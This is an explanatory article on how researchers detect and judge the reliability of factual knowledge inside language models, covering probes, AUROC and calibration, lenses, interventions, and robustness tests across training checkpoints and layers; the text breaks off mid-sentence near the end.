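# How the reliability of a neural network's internal factual knowledge develops across training and layers

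## What it means for a network to hold a fact, and how that is detected

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Training on very large collections of text teaches it to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The fact is spread across numbers adjusted during training, rather than stored as a database entry, and it shows up in other numbers that the network computes anew for each text. Since 2022, researchers have built tools that read these computed numbers directly to find out whether a sentence the model has just processed is true, or whether the answer it is about to give is right. How reliable these readings are depends on how long the model has trained and how deep in the network they are taken.

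### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "capital" can take in something from the vector at "Paris". The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what was already there. In the notation of Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, which leaves out a rescaling step,

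$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so most studies read the activation at the last token of a statement, which can draw on the whole statement.

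The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each attention and MLP part does. They start random. At each training step, an optimisation procedure runs the model on a batch of text, measures how poorly it predicted each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights after a given step. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations differ with every text.

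Following a fact through training requires checkpoints, but most developers publish only the final weights. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides checkpoints for a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, in eight sizes from 70 million parameters in 6 layers to 12 billion in 36. The group trained each size once on the Pile, a public text collection, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. All sizes process the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at step 3,000 cannot come from the text they have processed by then.

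Pythia is weak by present standards. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) leaves out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they perform too poorly to be informative. The main newer choice is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters that first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly twenty times Pythia's total. They then trained on 100 billion tokens selected for code, mathematics and general knowledge, a stage called "midtraining", and after that on long documents. The team released checkpoints from these stages and from post-training, the later training on instructions, preferences and rewards that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

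Studies rarely test every checkpoint, and the spacing of those they choose limits what they can find. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Eleven of those fall within the first 512 steps, less than half a per cent of training. Evenly spaced checkpoints would miss anything that happens in that period.

### Four senses of holding a fact

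Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Paris, capital of, France). They draw thousands of these from Wikidata, a public database, and turn them into text with templates. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) adds the type of entity, since "Michael Jordan" could be the sportsman or the computer scientist. The claim that a model "holds" the Paris fact can still mean four things.

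Holding a fact can mean that the network's weights contain a *stored association*, meaning that some text about Paris leads the model to France. This association is a property of the checkpoint and exists even when the model isn't running.

Holding a fact can mean *retrieving the answer* during a single run. As the model processes "Paris is the capital of", the activation at "of" begins, at some layer, to favour "France" over other continuations.

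A *truth signal* is a difference between a model's activations on complete statements that are true and those that are false. For example, the activations at the end of "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" differ in a way that also separates other true sentences from other false ones. The model does not have to generate any text for this signal to be detected.

A *recall signal* is information in a model's activations about whether the model will answer correctly, present before it produces the answer. The activations carry this information after "Paris is the capital of", or even after the name "Paris" alone. The signal is about the model's own performance, since the text does not yet contain a claim that could be true or false.

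A network can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, gave Meta's LLaMA 3 8B trivia questions, first alone and then with an irrelevant passage. Accuracy fell from 70.8 to 57.9 per cent. The weights were identical in both runs, so the model presumably still stored the associations behind the lost answers but failed to retrieve them. A model can also retrieve a correct association and produce a false sentence. When Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the larger LLaMA-2-70B the words "The city of Paris is not in", the country it ranked highest was France.

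Evidence for a separate recall signal has been found for entities, for entity-relation pairs and for individual answers. Gottesman and Geva gave models little more than an entity's name, then trained a small classifier on activations from about three quarters of the way up the layers to predict what share of questions about that entity the model would answer correctly. Predicted and actual shares correlated at 0.58 to 0.68 across models. The popularity of the entity's Wikipedia page correlated with the actual shares at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the classifier was detecting more than fame. In the data of Tamoyan and colleagues, Google's small Gemma 2 2B was right about some attributes and wrong about others for 1,865 of 3,669 entities, so they predict recall for each pair of entity and relation. Liu and colleagues used the activation at the first token of the answer to predict, with roughly 75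 per cent accuracy, whether the answer was correct.

Comparing these numbers requires care because the studies define a right answer differently. Gottesman and Geva accept any output that contains a recognised alias of the correct answer. Tamoyan and colleagues grade token rankings instead of written answers. They call a fact known if more of the correct answer's tokens rank among the model's 500 most likely than in the bottom 30 per cent of the vocabulary. A model will almost never output a token it ranks 400th, so "known" in that study is a much weaker standard than "answered correctly".

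### Probes trained on labelled examples

The commonest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts a property of the text. For a truth probe, the researcher collects statements with known labels, runs the model on each one and saves the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. The model's own weights stay untouched. The probe then learns from most of the saved activations, and the researcher tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes

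$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector of learned weights of the same length, $b$ is a single learned number and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With labels $y = 1$ for true and $y = 0$ for false, training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

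An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 on a true statement and 2.303 on a false one, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the probe succeeds, true and false statements separate along the direction $w$ in activation space, which the literature calls a truth direction. A recall probe has the same form but uses different prompts and labels.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an early and influential nonlinear truth probe, a classifier trained to output the probability that a statement is true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, fitted separately to five layers of two 32-layer models. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of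 one subject. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that it reached 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 per cent when the model was asked directly with five worked examples in the prompt. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and taking the highest. It chooses the layer on a separate set of development examples, which matters because the best of thirty-odd layers on the test data will look good partly by luck.

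A more powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using the simplest probe that works and comparing its accuracy with that of the same probe trained on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to fit data. A linear probe has little such capacity, so its success suggests that the network already held the information in an accessible form. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

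### AUROC

Most studies score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs; the exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, and the probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, is about 0.17. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round.

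Test results for linear probes on the recall signal, from Tamoyan and colleagues, show why plain accuracy will not do:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.903 |

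The probe for the smallest Pythia model is more accurate than the probe for the largest. However, one label is far more common than the other in the smallest model's data, so a baseline that ignores the activations is at least as accurate. AUROC does not depend on the mix of labels, and by that measure the smallest model is close to guessing and the rest are far above it. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. A probe that scores every true statement at 0.52 and every false one at 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, even though its scores may not work as probabilities, which is what calibration measures.

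### Two ways of finding a direction without fitting a boundary

Logistic regression, which fits a linear probe by minimizing cross-entropy, finds a boundary that separates true and false statements well. Marks and Tegmark point out that the direction perpendicular to this boundary may not be the direction in which the model encodes truth. Suppose the statements also vary in another feature, such as whether they mention a large city, and the direction for that feature partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference. This improves classification, but the probe's direction now combines truth with a correction for city size.

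Their alternative, the difference-of-means or mass-mean probe, requires no optimisation. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

For new data of the same kind as the training data, the probe can correct for how the features vary together by using $p = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. The method depends heavily on balanced data, because any feature that is more common among the true statements than among the false ones becomes part of $\theta$.

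Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had earlier asked whether one could find such a direction without labels at all. Their reason was that humans may be unable to label the questions that matter most. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^{+}$) and once with "No" ($x^{-}$), and takes the activation for each. Every $x^{+}$ ends in "Yes", which would be an easy and useless thing to detect, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the $x^{+}$ and the average "No" activation from all the $x^{-}$. It then trains a linear probe to minimise, averaged over pairs,

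$$\big[p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\}^2$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. To answer a question, the method averages $p(x^{+})$ and $1 - p(x^{-})$ and compares the result with 0.5.

Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own outputs, adjusted for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2 per cent, and a supervised linear probe averaged 83.7. When prompts to one model, UnifiedQA, began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1 to 83.8. This is direct evidence that the accuracy of an internal reading can hold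 steady when the accuracy of the output falls.

The result is weaker evidence about stored facts than it looks, for two reasons. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better one. Most of their datasets also test whether a model can judge the sentiment, topic or implications of a passage in the prompt, not whether it can recall a fact such as the capital of France. Later work found problems with the method itself. It detects whichever feature is most prominent after the yes-no difference is removed, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that this feature may not be knowledge. EleutherAI reports that results vary so much between runs, datasets and models that finding a good probe may take many attempts.

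### Lenses and sparse autoencoders

A probe answers a question that the researcher has chosen in advance. To watch an answer form, one can use the model's own output step instead. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, as though the model stopped at that layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_\ell)$$

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer, so a researcher can see where "France" enters the top candidates and where it reaches first place. But the lens uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which fits the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may encode the same information differently. A low rank for "France" at layer 6 may mean that the model has not retrieved the answer, or that the lens does not fit that layer.

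The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer,

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

and trains the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final output, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. This repairs the mismatch at a price. The training target is the final answer, so the tuned lens tends to show that answer and can skip over intermediate results that the model computes on the way, as Barez and colleagues observe. Both lenses track the answer being retrieved. Neither gives a verdict on truth, and a lens will display a wrong answer forming just as clearly as a right one.

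Lens readings can still serve as inputs to a recall probe. Liu and colleagues computed, at each layer, how spread out the lens probabilities were and how high the eventual output token ranked, and trained a classifier on these features. On trivia questions, the classifier judged whether LLaMA 2 13B's answers were correct with 77.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.9 per cent for asking the model for its confidence and 59.1 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. For LLaMA 3 8B, however, asking the model to rate its own answer did as well as the lens, at about 78 to 79 per cent.

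Sparse autoencoders start from no particular question. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder $E$ turns the activation into a list of dictionary coefficients $z = E(h)$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

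over a large sample of text. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most coefficients at zero. With luck each dictionary entry then responds to one recognisable thing. Labels come in only afterwards, when the researcher checks which entries are active on, say, facts the model recalls and silent on facts it misses. Tamoyan and colleagues did this on the Gemma 2 models and found much the same pattern across layers as with linear probes, so they used the far cheaper probes for the rest of their study. Barez and colleagues list known faults, among them dictionary entries that never activate, which can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a badly tuned autoencoder. For a property that one can already label, such as truth, they consider a probe the more direct tool.

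### Interventions

Probes, lenses and autoencoders show what information an observer can decode from an activation, but not whether the model's later layers use it. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find which activations in LLaMA-2-13B affect whether it labels a statement true. They gave the model a prompt with two city statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third, that Chicago is in Canada, for it to label. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true. They saved every activation from the Toronto run, then reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and one token position with its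 Toronto counterpart and recording how far the output shifted towards TRUE. Three groups of activations affected the output: those over the city name, those over the last word and full stop of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict. The second group plausibly holds a judgement on the statement as a whole, and the truth probes in their paper read it.

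In the second stage they added a probe's direction to that group while the model processed false statements, to see whether it would call them true. If $PD$ stands for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the measure of success is

$$\frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

where $PD^{+}$ and $PD^{-}$ are the averages for true and false statements without interference, and $PD^{-}_{*}$ is the average for false statements with the direction added. Zero means no effect. One means that the model labels false statements as true with the confidence it normally has for true ones.

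Researchers trained the probes on statements about cities and intervened on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the intervention scored 0.13 with the logistic regression direction and 0.77 with the difference-of-means direction, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their directions affect the model's output. On LLaMA-2-70B the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

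An intervention can show that a model's output depends on a direction without establishing that the direction encodes truth. In the same experiment, Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from text with no factual content, separating likely from unlikely last words. It was a poor truth classifier, but it still scored 0.70 when added to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter model. They explain this partly by noting that, for the Spanish statements, being true and being probable text are almost perfectly correlated.

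Amnesic probing removes information instead of adding it. It subtracts each activation's component along the probe's direction and measures what the model can no longer do. A clear drop in performance suggests that the model was using the removed information, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If performance does not drop, that is only weak evidence that the model was not using the information, since it may have a second copy or reach the answer another way.

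### Two controls

Probes in general risk detecting how probable a sentence is instead of whether it is true, because most true sentences about capitals are also the ones that occur in ordinary text. The first way to reduce this risk is to build the data from minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one respect and have opposite labels, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy". "France" must also appear in false statements and "Italy" in true ones, or a probe can score well by detecting the name of the country.

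Negated statements provide a stronger test because they can reverse the correlation between truth and probability. Marks and Tegmark measured how strongly the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted. For statements about Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that only detects probable text will therefore do well on the plain statements and fall below chance on the negated ones. The probe trained on likely and unlikely text showed this pattern, while those trained on true and false statements generally did better. This is fairly good evidence that large models encode something about truth beyond plausibility, at least for simple and uncontroversial statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that such statements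 cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

The other control tests whether the probe could have built the distinction from the words alone. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on activations from its 12th layer, using statements about which class an animal belongs to. On held-out statements, the AUROC was 0.50 for both logistic regression and a support vector machine (another linear method), 0.52 for a small neural network and 0.58 for difference of means. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0.

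A random network's activations still carry scrambled information about its input tokens, so its score measures how much of the separation comes from wording alone. Here that was almost none, so the separation must come from training. The test covers only one topic and one layer, and it doesn't identify which property the trained network separates. A network that separated statements by familiarity would pass as easily as one that separated them by truth, so the test has to be used alongside the negated pairs. Repeating it during training takes little compute. Every Pythia run includes an untrained network as its step-0 checkpoint, and any later gain in a probe's score over that checkpoint comes from training.

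## What makes an internal representation reliable, and how that is measured

A probe that scores 1.0 on a trained network and about 0.5 on a randomly initialized one has detected something the network learned in training, but its readings may still be unreliable. "Reliable" can mean three things here. First, it can mean that the representation matches the world, so that the network encodes true claims as true. Second, it can mean that the representation matches what the model consistently treats as true across wordings, tasks and contexts, even where the model is wrong. Third, it can mean that the probe reads the representation correctly, whatever the representation contains.

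Suppose a truth probe gives a score of 0.9 to the sentence "People use only ten per cent of their brains", a widespread misconception. A researcher who checks an encyclopedia will record an error, but the error could have at least three causes. The network may encode the claim as true because its training text often repeats it, in which case the probe worked and the network is wrong. The network may instead encode the claim as false, while the probe, which was trained on sentences about capitals and animals, detects whether a claim is widely asserted rather than whether it is true. Or the network may have no settled encoding of the claim, and the probe's reading changes from true to false when the sentence is reworded as "Ninety per cent of the human brain goes unused."

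Ordinary test sets rarely distinguish these situations. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, researchers need settled, unambiguous claims to train and test a probe, and the truth of such claims coincides with many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners. Misconceptions are useful test cases because they are widely believed but researchers know they are false. However, a probe that detects whether scientists accept a claim, rather than whether it is true, would also pass this test.

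### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks items, also called discrimination, so AUROC alone doesn't show where to set the threshold between "true" and "false", or what a probe score of 0.8 means. AUROC also pools every item in the test set. If a probe has learned which questions are easy, and answers to easy questions are mostly right, the pooled AUROC will be high even when the probe cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

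Calibration concerns the scores themselves. Among statements that a calibrated probe scores at about 0.8, about 80 per cent are true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the $N$ test statements into $M$ bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

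where $|B_m|$ is the number of statements in bin $m$, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean score and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are true. For a recall probe, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

Suppose a test set has 50 true and 50 false statements, and a probe gives every true one 0.95 and every false one 0.85.

| Bin | Statements | Mean score | Share true | Gap |
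|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

The AUROC is 1, because every true statement scores higher than every false one. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45, which is very poor. If the scores are read as probabilities, each false statement appears 85 per cent likely to be true, and a cut-off of 0.5 labels everything true. A cut-off of 0.9 labels every statement correctly, but finding it requires labelled examples.

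ECE can also be misleading. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement has an ECE of zero on this test set, but it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. ECE also depends on the mix of labels. With 90 true statements and 10 false ones, the ECE of the probe in the table improves from 0.45 to 0.13, although its scores haven't changed. Averaging within bins can also hide errors. The earlier probe that scores true statements at 0.52 and false ones at 0.51 puts them all in one bin, with a mean score of 0.515 and half the statements true, so its ECE is only 0.015.

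For graded readings, Herrmann and Levinstein recommend a strictly proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting their actual degree of confidence. A common example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label, so lower is better. The probe in the table ranks perfectly but gets 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. Reporting both a ranking measure and a calibration measure helps readers avoid mistaking good ranking for good calibration.

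*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a real case close to the worked example. The researchers asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. Yet the margin between its scores for YES and for NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The margins were too high, offset from the cut-off by 4.6 standard deviations. Shifting the cut-off by one number, which the researchers fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt removed nearly all of the offset and gave 82 per cent. The premises were in the prompt, so the task tests reasoning and not recall, but it shows that a badly placed threshold can make a model look ignorant.

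### Rewording

A probe trained on plain sentences may fail on reworded ones either because the network encodes the reworded sentences less clearly, or because it encodes them just as clearly but in a way that the probe's decision boundary doesn't fit. Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to Azaria and Mitchell's true-false statements. Probe accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. This result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

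Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a fresh probe on each reworded version of the data, so that poor performance could not be blamed on a boundary learned from the original wording. They tested ten models on four datasets, which were Azaria and Mitchell's statements, MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (questions that take some reasoning), and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). They added typos and stray punctuation, put clauses into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. For each version they compared a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when a prompt asks about the statement.

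To put such different changes on one scale, they computed the perplexity of each version,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text improbable. On OLMo, whose training text is public, it tracked how often the word sequences occurred in that text, so it serves as a rough measure of how unlike the training data a statement is.

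On the original true-false statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural-network probe and −0.64 for P(True). The decline appeared on every dataset and was steepest on MMLU. It was about as steep for misconceptions as for simple facts. Among the models compared, the neural-network probe's AUROC fell fastest for Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53) and slowest for Gemma-3 4B (−0.07), so larger size did not prevent the decline. On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, AUROC started higher but fell at least as fast as on the full set.

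This is fairly strong evidence that the encoding itself weakens, at least in the form that such probes can read. However, negation did no harm once the neural network had been retrained on negated sentences, so the earlier failure on negation probably came from the probe. Translation lowered AUROC sharply but barely raised perplexity, so unfamiliar text, as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the drop. Some changes may also destroy information before the network can encode it, since a typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city is meant. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are artificial. They did not test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically and matter more in ordinary use.

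A probe also misses any change in an activation that doesn't cross the probe's decision boundary. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such changes directly, without a truth probe. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, contains 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, and 76,766 queries that ask for them in different phrasings, formats, contexts and languages. They ran 16 models from four families and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, which measures retrieval rather than a truth signal.

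Translating a question into French moves the activations of all facts in a similar way, and such a shared shift says little about any one fact. For each kind of change, the researchers therefore fitted a common rotation, rescaling and shift, which accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the squared movement, and removed it. They divided what was left by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type. Taking the median over the kinds of change and the average over the last quarter of the layers gives a drift $d$, and the stability score is

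$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

A fact scores 0.5 if its representation drifts as far as the typical distance to a different fact. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on factual items, which corresponds to a drift of about one and a half times that distance. Llama 3 70B had the highest average, 0.638.

Models often answer correctly even though their activations drift considerably, and this drift is associated with later errors. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, accuracy on kinds of query not used to compute the stability score was 83.8 per cent for high-stability items and 66.3 per cent for low-stability ones. Familiarity may partly explain the association, since well-known facts could have both more stable activations and more stable answers. Adding drift to a classifier that predicted changed answers from the model, the relation and the kind of query raised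 AUROC by only 1.2 points. Stability also did not increase steadily with model size or accuracy. From the 14-billion to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811 while average stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

Shi and colleagues also intervened by replacing the activation for an altered query with the one from the original question or, as a control, with one from a different item of the same type. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the way through the layers, the two replacements restored the right answer about equally often (0.38 and 0.36). In the final quarter, the original question's activation restored it at a rate of 0.87, and the control at 0.07. The late activations therefore carry the specific answer, but this is less surprising than it may seem, because an activation so close to the output largely determines what the model will write.

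The stability score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A model could get an excellent score while retrieving a wrong answer, such as the ten-per-cent figure, from an extremely steady activation.

### Changed assumptions

Besides rewording a claim, one can test reliability by leaving the claim unchanged and changing which other statements count as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, with a procedure called P-StaT. They took statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, and added statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). Others use invented names that should not have appeared in any model's training data ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

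For the internal test, they trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled one group of fictional or invented statements as true and trained it again. For the behavioural test, they put 100 such statements in front of a real one and asked the model whether the real one was true, false or neither. In both cases they counted retractions, the true statements that lose their status:

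$$\rho = \frac{|\{\text{judged true before, not after}\}|}{|\{\text{judged true before}\}|}$$

Across 21 models, the median rate for probes stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medical treatments and 8 per cent for definitions. Prompted answers were far less stable. With invented statements in the prompt, the median model retracted 51 to 53 per cent of true city statements, depending on how the names were made up, and 49 to 67 per cent of definitions. Fictional statements caused fewer retractions, at 17 to 27 per cent for cities and 29 to 34 per cent for definitions. Retractions clustered around ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio, and around rare or technical words.

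The probe test and the prompt test change different things. In the probe test, the model processes each test statement exactly as before, and only the labels for training the classifier differ. A low rate means that the activations for true statements are far enough from those for invented ones for the classifier's boundary to stay roughly in place. In the prompt test, the model first reads 100 odd sentences, which can change its activations for the statement that follows. The low probe rates are therefore evidence about how the activations are arranged and how stable the classifier is, but not evidence that the internal signal would survive the prompts that changed the answers.

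A later paper comes closer to testing that. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from an idea in formal epistemology that a belief should stay probable when combined with anything else the person doesn't reject. Suppose a model gives "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" equally high probability, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The Oslo belief is then the more fragile one. The paper defines the graded stability of a believed statement $P$ as

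$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X \setminus \{P\}|}$$

where $X$ contains the statements that a probe classifies as true or as neither true nor false, and $t$ is the lowest probability of truth among those it classifies as true. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers run the sentence "Given $x$, $P$" through the model and apply a probe trained on such conditionals. This time the model does process the changed context.

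The median of the average stabilities of 12 models was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical indications. A stability of 0.88 means that a typical belief about a city stays above the threshold for 88 of every 100 statements placed in front of it. The strength of the probe's reading of the belief by itself predicts some, but less than half, of the variation in stability between statements. The remaining variation is at least partly systematic, because stability tends to be low for the same statements in different models. This overlap could reflect how the models organise what they have learned, or features of the sentences that affect every probe in the same way.

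The ranking of the statements is more robust than their absolute scores. The estimate lowers the score of $P$ when there is uncertainty about $x$, even if $x$ is unrelated to $P$. A second estimator that corrects for this pushes most scores towards 1.

To test whether stability matters for behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs with similar probability but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. But the effects were small, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. Dies and colleagues also note that a wrong judgement that withstood all counterevidence would be highly stable without being reliable.

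### Knowledge that the output does not show

Another check is whether a probe agrees with the model's own answers, but the result is hard to interpret. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two linear probes on the same activations, one for the correct option and one for the option the model will choose. The second probe is often more than 90 per cent accurate. High agreement may therefore mean that a probe intended to detect truth is instead predicting the model's answer, including its mistakes. If the two disagree, the probe may be wrong, or the network may encode information that its answers don't reflect. The paper's probe for the correct option was more accurate than the models' own answers, which fits the second explanation.

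Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned that possibility into a measurable claim. For each question they collect correct and incorrect candidate answers, score every candidate, and compute the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

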